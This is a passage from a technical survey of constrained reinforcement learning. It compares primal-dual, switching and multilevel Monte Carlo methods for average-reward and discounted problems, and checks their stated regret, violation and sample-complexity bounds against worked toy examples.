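The difference between the two end terms is bounded. The terms in the last sum have mean zero given the past, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add. If $|f|\le1$ and $|h|$ is at most of order $C=C_{\mathrm{hit}}+C_{\mathrm{tar}}$, the mean squared error of an $N$-step average is of order $C^2/N$. If the chain starts in the recurrent class, the target time $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ replaces $C$.

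In the cool/hot chain, the terms of the last sum have an average variance of 0.48, which gives the spread mentioned earlier of about 700 after a million steps. In the work/rest cycle, these terms are zero because the next state is certain, and the sum of $f$ never exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.

The published proof fails for periodic chains because it bounds $h$ by summing the distance between the state distribution and the long-run distribution over all steps. In the work/rest cycle each distance is 1/2, so the sum is infinite. A lemma by Ganesh and Aggarwal repairs the argument. It shows that the time-averaged distribution after $t$ steps is within $C/t$ of the long-run one, because deviations in opposite directions cancel. This bounds $h$ by a multiple of $C$, so only the constant changes.

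### The bound and the constants behind it

Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ measure the approximation errors of the policy class and the critic. The theorem states

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Regret}(T)]=\tilde O\Big(T\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}}\big)+C_{\mathrm{tar}}^2C\sqrt T\Big),$$

and the same bound for the violation. If both errors are 0.0001, the first term is 20,000 after a million steps, while $\sqrt T$ is only 1,000. The violation bound adds up $b-J_g^{\pi_k}$ over the agent's policies, so it concerns their long-run utility gains and not the utility the agent collects. Both bounds hold only in expectation.

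The MLMC estimator needs neither $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$ nor $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$, because it draws its sample lengths from a fixed distribution. Other parts of the algorithm do depend on these constants:

- The burn-in length depends on $C_{\mathrm{hit}}$. A single burn-in of $\sqrt T$ steps would avoid this, since it adds at most $\sqrt T$ to the regret. For the break-in machine, it would be long enough in runs of more than about 5 million steps.
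- The proof limits the critic's step size by a quantity that shrinks as $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ and $\log T$ grow. This forces the number of critic updates per epoch to grow at least like $C_{\mathrm{tar}}^2\log^2T$, although the theorem prescribes order $\log T$. For the cool/hot machine with one feature per state and a million steps, the condition requires about 230 million updates per epoch.
- The actor's step size is of order $1/\sqrt T$. With this choice, a term in the proof is of order $C_{\mathrm{tar}}^2C^2\sqrt T$, but its constants disappear in a later simplification. Recovering the stated bound requires dividing the step size by about $C_{\mathrm{tar}}C$, which the agent would have to know.

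For the break-in machine, $C_{\mathrm{tar}}=2$ and $C=52$, so the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ is 208 in the stated bound but 10,816 in the proof. In Ganesh and Aggarwal's unconstrained bound, the factor is $C^2C_{\mathrm{tar}}+C_{\mathrm{tar}}=5{,}410$. The proof thus supports the $\sqrt T$ rate after some repairs, but not the improved dependence on the constants.

### Keeping a neural critic almost linear

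A neural critic can represent value functions that a linear critic with poorly chosen features cannot. But its output is not linear in its weights, so the convergence argument for linear updates does not apply directly. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) analyses address this by considering a very wide network whose weights stay close to their random starting values, where the output is almost linear in the weights.

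A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units shows why width helps. For an input $x$ of length at most 1, let its output be

$$Q(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^mb_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

where each $b_i$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and training changes the weight vectors $w_i$. Suppose the activation function $\sigma$ has first and second derivatives of at most 1 in size, and all the weights together stay within distance $R$ of their starting values. The linear part of the change in output can then be as large as $R$, but the error of the linear approximation is at most $R^2/(2\sqrt m)$. Each unit moves so little that the curvature of $\sigma$ hardly matters, while the many small changes still add up.

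The required width grows quickly. The slow cool/hot machine has a bias span of 20, so the critic's output must vary by about 10 in each direction, which requires $R\ge10$. Under this bound, keeping the linearization error below 0.01 then requires 25 million hidden units. At any fixed width, some linearization error can remain no matter how long the agent learns.

Satheesh, Barman, Mondal and Aggarwal applied this approach to constrained problems in a March 2026 preprint, *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic and General Policy Parameterization*. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (Naskar and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that their method achieves an average optimality gap and constraint violation of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to approximation errors, without requiring the mixing time. This is slower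 than the $T^{-1/2}$ rate achieved with linear critics.

Naskar and Aggarwal trace the slower rate to the projection that keeps the weights near their starting values. Suppose the correct value of a weight is 0.9, the permitted range is from −1 to 1, and noisy estimates are 0.4 or 1.4 with equal probability. The mean of the estimates is correct, but projection turns 1.4 into 1, which lowers the mean to 0.7. Noise thus creates bias, which the agent can reduce only by running the critic for longer.

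A rough calculation gives the same exponent. If the critic uses $n$ samples per policy update, its bias is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The agent can make only $T/n$ updates, which leaves an optimization error of order $\sqrt{n/T}$. The two balance at $n=\sqrt T$, where both are of order $T^{-1/4}$.

### Randomizing the length of critic training

In their July 2026 preprint, Naskar and Aggarwal reach $T^{-1/2}$ by also applying MLMC to the number of critic updates. The agent draws an integer $j\ge1$ with probability $2^{-j}$. It trains the critic for $H_0$ updates to get a base estimate, then continues to $2^jH_0$ updates, unless this exceeds a maximum of order $T$. Finally, it adds to the base estimate

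$$2^j\big(\text{estimate after }2^jH_0\text{ updates}-\text{estimate after }2^{j-1}H_0\text{ updates}\big).$$

The factor $2^j$ cancels the probability $2^{-j}$, so in expectation the differences add up to the result of the longest training run. A second MLMC estimator sets the trajectory length for each critic update. Together, the two estimators have the same bias as about $T$ critic updates, but the expected number of samples grows only like a power of $\log T$.

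The number of steps is low only on average. About one draw in a thousand gives $j=10$, which makes the training run 1,024 times as long as the base run and multiplies the difference between the two estimates by the same number. The theorem therefore bounds the expected number of steps and the expected errors. Its guarantees hold with high probability over the critic's random starting weights, but they do not bound the regret of a single run with high probability.

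The NTK approach also gives up the ability to learn new features from experience, which is much of what makes neural networks useful in practice. Naskar and Aggarwal's critic updates use the network's gradient at its starting weights, so the critic works much like a linear model with a very large number of random features. The theorem still requires an ergodic process, and Satheesh and Aggarwal list neural critics for unichain problems as future work.

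### Why uncertain dynamics break strong duality

All the methods so far assume that the transition probabilities remain the same. In *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025), the agent trains on a nominal model but must satisfy its constraints under every model in a surrounding uncertainty set. The problem is to maximize a policy's lowest reward gain over this set, $\underline J_r^\pi$, while keeping its lowest utility gain over the set, $\underline J_g^\pi$, at or above $b$.

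One such set lets an adversary choose the next state with probability $R$. For the cool/hot machine with $R=0.05$, the adversary always chooses the hot state. A cool machine then overheats with probability 0.145 instead of 0.1, and a hot one cools with probability 0.38 instead of 0.4. The worst-case gain is 0.724, compared with 0.8 in the nominal model. The paper also covers sets based on total variation and Wasserstein distances.

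Strong duality can fail in robust problems because the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the utility. For example, suppose a machine earns utility 1 when idle and reward 1 when working. A working machine becomes idle with probability 0.1. When it is idle, the operator can wait or try to start it, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.4. The machine must be idle at least half the time.

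The reward is lowest if the button rarely works, but the utility is lowest if it works often. If the operator presses the button with probability $p$ whenever the machine is idle, the worst-case gains are

$$\underline J_r=\frac{0.1p}{0.1+0.1p},\qquad \underline J_g=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.4p}.$$

The constraint requires $p\le0.25$, so the best worst-case reward is 0.2. But for any fixed $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is largest at $p=0$ or $p=1$. These policies have worst-case gains of $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.2)$. Their Lagrangian values are equal at $\lambda=0.625$, which gives a dual optimum of 0.3125 and a duality gap of 0.1125. Without uncertainty, a single model would determine both gains, and the gap would disappear. A small chance that the button works by itself would make the process ergodic and hardly change these figures.

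### Switching between reward and constraint

Satheesh and colleagues therefore use no dual variable. With their costs translated into rewards and utilities, the method solves

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{\frac{1-\underline J_r^\pi}{w},\;b-\underline J_g^\pi+\delta^*\Big\},$$

where $w$ is a large fixed weight and $\delta^*\ge0$ is the slack that the optimal policy has in the constraint. In each iteration, the critic estimates both terms, and the actor updates the policy to reduce the larger one. If there are several constraints, it considers the one with the largest violation. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest maximum found during training.

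For the machine with the start button, $\delta^*=0$. To find a policy within $\varepsilon=0.1$ of the optimum, the method sets $w=4/\varepsilon=40$. If the operator always presses the button, the reward term is $0.5/40=0.0125$ and the constraint term is 0.3, so the actor works on the constraint. Near the optimum, the reward term is about 0.02, and the actor switches to improving the reward once the utility shortfall falls below that.

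The paper claims a sample complexity of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ with positive slack and $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ without it. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, that is 100 million samples with slack and a trillion without. The slack condition is much stronger than the Slater condition, because the optimal policy itself must exceed the threshold. The start-button example doesn't satisfy the slack condition, since its optimal policy has a worst-case utility of exactly 0.5.

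The proof appears to support only weaker rates. Bringing the reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum requires solving the combined objective to within $\varepsilon/w$, but the proof estimates the critic's values only to within order $\varepsilon$. Correcting this multiplies the number of samples by $w^2$. Without slack, the total becomes $\varepsilon^{-8}$. With slack, the exponent of $\varepsilon$ stays at −4, but the dependence on the slack worsens from $\delta^{*-2}$ to $\delta^{*-4}$.

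The result also comes from a preprint and does not bound regret. The algorithm is tabular and samples a next state for every state-action pair in each iteration, which requires a simulator. The analysis assumes ergodicity under every policy and every model in the uncertainty set. It also assumes that a policy's worst-case performance gap is at most a constant times a quantity computed with the nominal model's state distribution.

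### Beyond a single recurrent class

Policy-gradient theory has only begun to cover multichain processes, where a policy may have several recurrent classes. Lee and Ryu (2026) study these processes without constraints in the preprint *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, and report finding no earlier policy-gradient results for multichain or weakly communicating problems. According to Satheesh and Aggarwal, an algorithm for multichain problems would have to identify the best recurrent class without making its gradient estimates unstable.

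For weakly communicating problems, a class of policies that take every action with positive probability avoids the difficulty in principle, because each policy has a single recurrent class. But the constants can be very large. If the operator of the two-mode machine must leave each mode with probability at least 0.01, $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ can be as high as 50. The factor $C_{\mathrm{tar}}^2C$ is then 125,000, so even the stated bound of Satheesh and Aggarwal falls below $T$ only after about 16 billion steps. Lowering the minimum probability toward zero would raise $C_{\mathrm{tar}}$ without limit.

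## Discounted constrained problems

Discounting removes the need for a single recurrent class. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the value $V_r^\pi(s)$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy and starting state, even in a multichain process or a cycle that never mixes. The constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad(1-\gamma)\,V_g^\pi(\rho)\ge b,$$

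where $\rho$ is a distribution over starting states and $V^\pi(\rho)$ is the average of $V^\pi(s)$ over it. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps $b$ and the Slater margin $\delta$ on the per-step scale of the earlier sections. Most papers omit it, so their error $\varepsilon$ refers to the total discounted value and equals $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ per step.

### What discounting replaces, and what it ignores

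Planning also converges without any condition on how states connect. For a fixed policy, the discounted Bellman operator turns a guess $V$ into a new one,

$$(\mathcal B V)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

If two guesses of the value function differ by at most $c$ in every state, then after one discounted Bellman update they differ by at most $\gamma c$. The average-reward equation lacks this contraction property. At $\gamma=0.99$, about 230 updates reduce any initial error tenfold.

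Strong duality becomes simpler too. Let $q(s,a)$ be the discounted fraction of time in each state-action pair, with weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ on step $t$. The flow constraints are now

$$\sum_a q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,q(s',a').$$

These equations have exactly one solution for each stationary policy. Every point of the polytope therefore corresponds to a stationary policy, and linear-programming duality applies to every finite process with a feasible constraint.

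The one-way machine, which had a duality gap under the average criterion, shows a drawback of discounting. It earns utility 1 on each step that it stays in mode 1, and reward 1 on every step after it has moved to mode 2. With $b=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that leaves mode 1 with probability 0.0099 per step has a normalized utility of 0.5 and a normalized reward of 0.495. This reward equals the dual optimum, so there is no duality gap, but the machine leaves mode 1 after about 100 steps on average and never earns utility again.

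With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation 500 steps ahead has a weight of $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$. All the steps after the 500th together make up 0.66 percent of the total weight, so what happens there barely affects the constraint. Even with $b=0.9$, an agent can satisfy the constraint by earning full utility for 230 steps and none afterward, which gives a normalized utility of 0.901 but a long-run average of 0. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 increases the weight 500 steps ahead to 0.95, but it also makes the bounds below far larger because they contain high powers of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

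### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, analyze a method called NPG-PD, which they had introduced in 2020. It relies on the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, the gain from taking action $a$ now instead of following the policy. With $A_\lambda=A_r+\lambda A_g$, each update computes

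$$\begin{aligned}w_k&\in\arg\min_w\;\mathbb E\Big[\big(A_{\lambda_k}(s,a)-w^\top\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a\mid s)\big)^2\Big],\\ \theta_{k+1}&=\theta_k+\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\,w_k,\\ \lambda_{k+1}&=\Big[\lambda_k+\eta_2\Big(\frac b{1-\gamma}-V_g^{\pi_k}(\rho)\Big)\Big]_{[0,\,2/\delta]}.\end{aligned}$$

The first line is a regression. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ measures how each parameter affects the probability of an action, so $w_k$ is a change in the parameters that makes actions with a high advantage more likely. With a softmax policy that has one parameter per state-action pair, the update is the same exponential reweighting that MDP-EXP2 uses.

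The analysis does not need mixing, because the identity behind MDP-EXP2 has a discounted version:

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\pi_k}(\rho)=\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^*,\,a\sim\pi^*}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big],$$

where the discounted visit frequencies of $\pi^*$, written $d^*$, replace its long-run ones. For tabular softmax policies and exact values, Ding and colleagues bound the average reward gap over $K$ updates by $7/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt K)$, however many states and actions there are. At $\gamma=0.99$, this falls below the largest possible value of 100 after 490,000 updates.

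Strong duality may fail for a restricted policy class, as the switching example showed. Ding and colleagues avoid needing it by comparing the agent with the best policy overall and adding an error term for the class. Let $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ be the mean squared error of the fitted advantages on the states and actions that $\pi^*$ visits. With $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}=0.0001$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem's error term is 120, again more than the largest possible value. A lemma used in the proof gives 21, which is still 0.21 per step. A root-mean-square regression error of only 0.01 can therefore weaken the guarantee, because the bound multiplies it by powers of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$.

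When the agent has to estimate the advantages, $K$ updates leave an error of order $1/\sqrt K$, and $n$ trajectories per update leave one of order $1/\sqrt n$. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ then takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories each, or $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories in total, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ in the 2020 analysis. This count leaves out the dependence on the discount factor $\gamma$. The terms in the theorem imply a further factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

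### Alternating between reward and constraint

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no dual variable. Before each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's utility. If the estimate is below the threshold by more than a fixed tolerance, the algorithm takes a step that increases utility. Otherwise, it adds the policy to a list of candidates and takes a step that increases reward. At the end, it returns a random policy from the list.

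CRPO's rule responds to a violation immediately, whereas the dual variable in a primal-dual method has to build up before it can correct a violation, and it stays positive for a while after the constraint holds again. CRPO also does not require knowing $\delta$. Every candidate policy has passed the test, so each one satisfies the constraint up to the tolerance and the estimation error. NPG-PD bounds only an average over its policies, in which surpluses offset shortfalls. However, CRPO's guarantee does not cover the policies that failed the test, although the agent also needs data from them.

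For policies and critics that are neural networks with $m$ hidden units, Xu and colleagues bound both the reward gap and the violation by order

$$\frac1{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}+\frac1{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}},$$

up to logarithms. At $\gamma=0.99$, the second term falls below 100 only when $m$ exceeds $10^{24}$. The network is therefore impossibly wide before the bound has any content. The theorem also sets a tolerance that contains $m/((1-\gamma)\sqrt K)$. Since a candidate's violation can be as large as the tolerance, the first term of the stated violation bound leaves out a factor of $m$.

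The experiments used much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units. Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two simulated control tasks, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), each with two constraints. Over ten random seeds, CRPO brought the constraint values below their limits faster and held them close to the limits. The primal-dual method also ended with a policy that met the constraints, but it tended to enforce them too much or too little along the way and earned less reward, even with the best dual step size Xu and colleagues found. The comparison supports the claim that switching is easier to tune, but it does not test an unbroken run, because both tasks restart after each attempt.

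### Momentum and the cost of the regression

Most of the samples in NPG-PD go into the regression for $w_k$. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) keeps the same two updates but solves the regression by accelerated stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent moves $w$ using only the latest noisy gradient. The accelerated version adds momentum, so each move also includes part of the earlier moves. Consistent gradient components then build up, while random ones tend to cancel. The algorithm then averages the values of $w$ from the second half of the iterations.

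The error in $w_k$ consists of bias and noise. Earlier analyses bounded the two together, which required about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ inner steps for each policy update. Mondal and Aggarwal show that the effect of the noise on the policy, unlike that of the bias, shrinks with the policy's step size. Because the regression's gradient is linear in $w$ and its estimates are unbiased, the mean of $w$ moves exactly as $w$ would without noise. The bias, which is the distance from this mean to the solution, therefore falls exponentially, and the number of inner steps only has to grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

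Ordinary gradient descent with a small constant step size also has this property, so the better exponent of $\varepsilon$ comes from separating bias and noise. Momentum mainly helps when some directions of the regression are much flatter than others.

The algorithm needs about $(1-\gamma)^{-6}\varepsilon^{-2}$ policy updates, and each gradient estimate takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, for a total of $(1-\gamma)^{-7}\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples up to logarithms. An approximation error remains and does not vanish. The best earlier rate, from a conservative variant of NPG-PD by Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, was $(1-\gamma)^{-8}\varepsilon^{-4}$. They first reported an exponent of −6 for $1-\gamma$ and later corrected it. The table shows the rates that Mondal and Aggarwal list for general parameterization, omitting constants and logarithms.

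| Method | Samples | At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | $(1-\gamma)^{-13}\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $10^{32}$ |
| NPG-PD, 2020 analysis | $(1-\gamma)^{-8}\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Conservative NPG-PD | $(1-\gamma)^{-8}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Accelerated method | $(1-\gamma)^{-7}\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $10^{16}$ |

The new method needs $10^{16}$ samples, which is 10,000 times fewer than the previous best, but a simulator that produces a million steps per second would still take about 300 years to generate them. The accuracy target is strict, since $\varepsilon=0.1$ in total value is an error of 0.001 per step. If an error of 0.01 per step is enough, then $\varepsilon=1$, the new method needs $10^{14}$ samples, and its advantage over the earlier method shrinks to a factor of 100.

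The rates also hide a dependence on the number of parameters. Mondal and Aggarwal assume that the matrix

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[u\,u^\top\big],\qquad u=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

has a smallest eigenvalue of at least $\mu>0$ for every policy, and that the gradients $u$ have length at most $G$. By the argument that earlier limited the exploration constant $\sigma$, $G^2/\mu$ is at least the number of parameters. According to their bound, reducing the bias tenfold takes $40\ln(10)\,G^2/\mu$ inner steps, which is at least 9,200 for 100 parameters. At $\gamma=0.99$ and about 300 environment steps per gradient estimate, a single policy update then takes almost 3 million steps. The assumption also excludes policies that can become nearly deterministic, because the gradients then almost vanish.

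Mondal and Aggarwal compare their rate with a lower bound of order $(1-\gamma)^{-5}\varepsilon^{-2}$ and correctly conclude that it is optimal in $\varepsilon$, but the comparison understates the remaining gap in $1-\gamma$. The lower bound applies to algorithms whose final policy must satisfy the constraint exactly, whereas their theorem allows a violation of $\varepsilon$. The known tabular rate for that easier task scales as $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$.

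### Where the samples come from

These methods estimate discounted values by running the agent from $\rho$ and stopping with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. The agent reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^{t-1}$, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted value. At $\gamma=0.99$, a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

Estimating the advantage requires more control over the environment. In the algorithms of Ding and colleagues and of Mondal and Aggarwal, a first run ends at some state-action pair, and a second run starts there to estimate $Q$. The agent then returns to the same state, draws a new action, and starts a third run to estimate $V$. A simulator can do this by reloading a saved state. The job scheduler would have to return all ten queues to their exact earlier lengths after serving jobs for another hundred steps or so, and then return to the start distribution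 for the next estimate. Ding and colleagues also draw the first state and action from an exploratory distribution, which has to cover the states and actions that the optimal policy visits.

CRPO uses different samples but does not avoid the problem. Its critic learns from states drawn from each policy's stationary distribution, which Xu and colleagues define only for ergodic chains. Learning therefore requires ergodicity, although the discounted problem itself does not. One long run could supply approximate samples if the agent waited for each policy to mix. But with neural networks, the policy update also needs states weighted by discounted visit frequencies, and sampling these requires repeated starts from the initial distribution.

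An agent without resets could wait until the start state recurs, but this again requires the recurrence assumption of Agrawal and Agrawal. Waiting would not help the agent return to an arbitrary one of $10^{20}$ states, and the agent could not return at all if an action had led it into a trap.

The theorems also concern sample complexity rather than regret. They address how many samples are needed to produce good policies, as judged by the policies' values from $\rho$. They do not account for the reward and utility that the agent collects while it gathers data, so a method can have good sample complexity even if its exploratory steps are disastrous. This is reasonable for training in a simulator, where no damage occurs, but not for a system that learns while it operates.

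### Sample complexity with a simulator

A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair on request. This makes exploration unnecessary, so the only question is how many samples a good policy requires. Researchers distinguish between relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may violate the constraint by up to $\varepsilon$, and strict feasibility, where it must satisfy the constraint and may fall short of optimal only in reward.

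Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, showed that about $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples per state-action pair are enough for tabular discounted problems in the relaxed case, where a small constraint violation is allowed. This matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems up to logarithmic factors.

Strict feasibility requires more samples because the algorithm has to aim for a higher threshold. Raising the threshold by $\Delta$ in total discounted value can lower the reward by $\lambda^*\Delta$, and $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\delta$. To guarantee a loss of no more than $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can raise the threshold by only $\varepsilon\delta$, and its estimates have to be accurate to that level. Since the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, it rises by a factor of $1/\delta^2$.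 Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order, which appears in the literature as $(1-\gamma)^{-5}\varepsilon^{-2}\zeta^{-2}$, where $\zeta=\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is the margin in total discounted utility.

For $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the relaxed rate is $10^8$ samples per state-action pair and the strict rate is $10^{10}$. The ten-state queue has 20 such pairs, so the totals are 2 billion and 200 billion samples.

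*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a corresponding result for the average criterion. Writing $e=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for the error per step puts the two on the same scale. Under strict feasibility, the numbers of samples per pair are of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,e^2\delta^2}\;\;\text{(discounted)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{B+H}{e^2\delta^2}\;\;\text{(average reward)}.$$

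The process constants $B$ and $H$ together limit the error from discounting, much as the span did earlier, and they replace the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The designer of a discounted problem chooses the horizon, but the environment determines $B+H$, which can be very large if states are poorly connected.

The average-reward algorithm solves a discounted problem with $1-\gamma=e\delta/(128(B+H))$. For $e=0.01$, $\delta=0.1$ and $B+H=100$, the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 12.8 million steps. At this horizon, the discounted rate would give about $10^{13}$ samples per pair, whereas the average-reward theorem gives $10^8$. The average-reward figure is smaller because errors are bounded by $B+H$ instead of the artificial horizon.

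*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives sample complexity bounds that grow linearly with the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and cubically under strict feasibility. These are upper bounds, so better algorithms may need fewer samples.

Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, solves the estimated problem by primal-dual updates, and returns a mixture of the policies it has produced. The agent draws one of these policies at random at the start and follows it. Even under strict feasibility, the constraint holds only on average over that draw, so the policy followed in a single run may violate it, as with the coin toss in the one-way machine.

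Function approximation can remove the need to sample every state-action pair. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies problems with linear features and recovers the tabular rates for both kinds of feasibility as a special case. This case requires $\varepsilon\le(1-\gamma)^2$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the total error must be at most 0.0001, and the rate for relaxed feasibility is at least $10^{14}$ samples per pair.

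A simulator may not be necessary if the environment resets. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that an agent in a tabular episodic problem can match the simulator rates through ordinary interaction, for both relaxed and strict feasibility. The agent can't sample any state it chooses, as it could with a simulator, and has to reach informative states by its own actions, but it still restarts after every $H$ steps.

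### Regret along one discounted stream

Regret for a discounted agent that never restarts needs a different definition. The sum $\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}r(s_t,a_t)$ is unsuitable, because at $\gamma=0.99$ nearly all of its weight falls on the first few hundred steps, before the agent has learned much. A better measure asks at every step how much the agent will lose from its present state:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\gamma(T)=\sum_{t=1}^T\big(V^*(s_t)-V_t(s_t)\big).$$

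Here $V^*$ is the optimal discounted value without a constraint, and $V_t(s_t)$ is the expected discounted reward the agent collects from step $t$ onward as it continues to learn.

Under this measure, falling into a trap adds only a bounded amount to the regret. One bad decision reduces the optimal value still available by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This loss counts in the regret terms of that step and all earlier steps, with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\ldots$ going backward. It therefore adds at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the regret, or 10,000 at $\gamma=0.99$, whether or not the agent can undo the decision. In the breakable machine, $V^*$ is 0 once the machine has broken, so the regret stops growing even though the machine earns nothing from then on. Breaking the machine can even be optimal. At $\gamma=0.99$, always running it fast is worth 50.3 and always running it gently is worth 50, so the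 optimal policy breaks it after 100 steps on average.

A constraint makes the definition harder. The natural counterpart for violation is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\Big(\frac b{1-\gamma}-V_{g,t}(s_t)\Big),$$

where $V_{g,t}(s_t)$ is the discounted utility that the agent will collect from step $t$ onward. The policy that is optimal from $\rho$ only has to satisfy the constraint from $\rho$, however, and can fall short from the states it reaches later. In the one-way machine with $b=0.5$, it eventually enters mode 2, from which no policy earns any utility. Each further step then adds 50 to the sum at $\gamma=0.99$, and the violation grows in proportion to $T$ even though the agent follows the optimal policy.

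A sublinear bound on this sum would therefore require that the agent can meet the constraint from every state it reaches, not only from the start, or can at least return soon enough to states where this is possible. This is again an assumption about how states connect. The reward benchmark would also have to change, since a policy that meets the constraint at every step may earn less than one that meets it only from $\rho$. NPG-PD, CRPO and the accelerated method bound neither sum.

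## What a bound on cumulative violation guarantees

A sublinear bound on violation limits the total shortfall in utility, but not when the shortfalls occur or how large they are. Suppose $b=0.5$ and the agent earns utility 1 at every step in the first half of a million-step run and 0 at every step in the second half. Its violation is

$$500{,}000\,(0.5-1)+500{,}000\,(0.5-0)=0 .$$

Likewise, if the job scheduler's queues were empty for three quarters of a run and full for the rest, the average queue length would exactly meet the limit of 25 jobs. This kind of offsetting is acceptable for a monthly energy budget, where energy saved early can be used later, but not for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving extra cautiously afterward.

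The state-augmentation algorithm of Yu and colleagues relies on this offsetting by design. It adds the running violation $z_t$ to the state, with $z_1=0$ and $z_{t+1}=z_t+b-g(s_t,a_t)$ up to rounding, and replaces the reward with

$$r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1}).$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative $z$, then rises quadratically and finally linearly. Its slope replaces the dual variable as the penalty weight on further violation. This keeps the reward function fixed, so changes in the weight no longer disturb the value estimates. Over the run, the differences in $\Phi$ between successive steps cancel and leave the total reward minus $\Phi(z_{T+1})$, so the penalty depends only on the final cumulative violation. With $b=0.5$ and a surplus of 1,000, the agent can go 2,000 steps without any utility before it faces a penalty.

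### Counting only the shortfalls

A stricter measure has to apply to policies rather than single steps. In the example of the machine with a fast and a gentle setting, the optimal policy chooses between the settings with a fair coin and earns no utility on half of its steps. Summing $\max\{0,b-g(s_t,a_t)\}$ over the steps would therefore give this policy a violation of $T/4$, even though it meets the constraint.

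Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, study episodic problems, where the agent follows one policy $\pi_k$ throughout episode $k$. Let $V_g^{\pi_k}$ be that policy's expected total utility over the $H$ steps. Their strong violation over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\max\big\{0,\;Hb-V_g^{\pi_k}\big\},$$

and strong regret counts only the shortfalls in reward in the same way. If the strong violation is at most $K^\alpha$, then at most $K^\alpha/\varepsilon$ episodes can have an expected shortfall of $\varepsilon$ or more. The signed measure gives no such limit, since a policy can be unsafe in every second episode and still have zero violation overall.

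### Why primal-dual methods oscillate

Take the fast/gentle machine again, with one decision per episode, and let $p_k$ be the probability of choosing the fast setting. The expected utility is $1-p_k$, so the dual update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k+\eta\,(p_k-0.5).$$

As long as the projection does not change $\lambda$, adding these updates gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^K(p_k-0.5)=\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

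The left side is the signed violation. It stays small whenever $\lambda$ stays bounded, however much $p_k$ moves.

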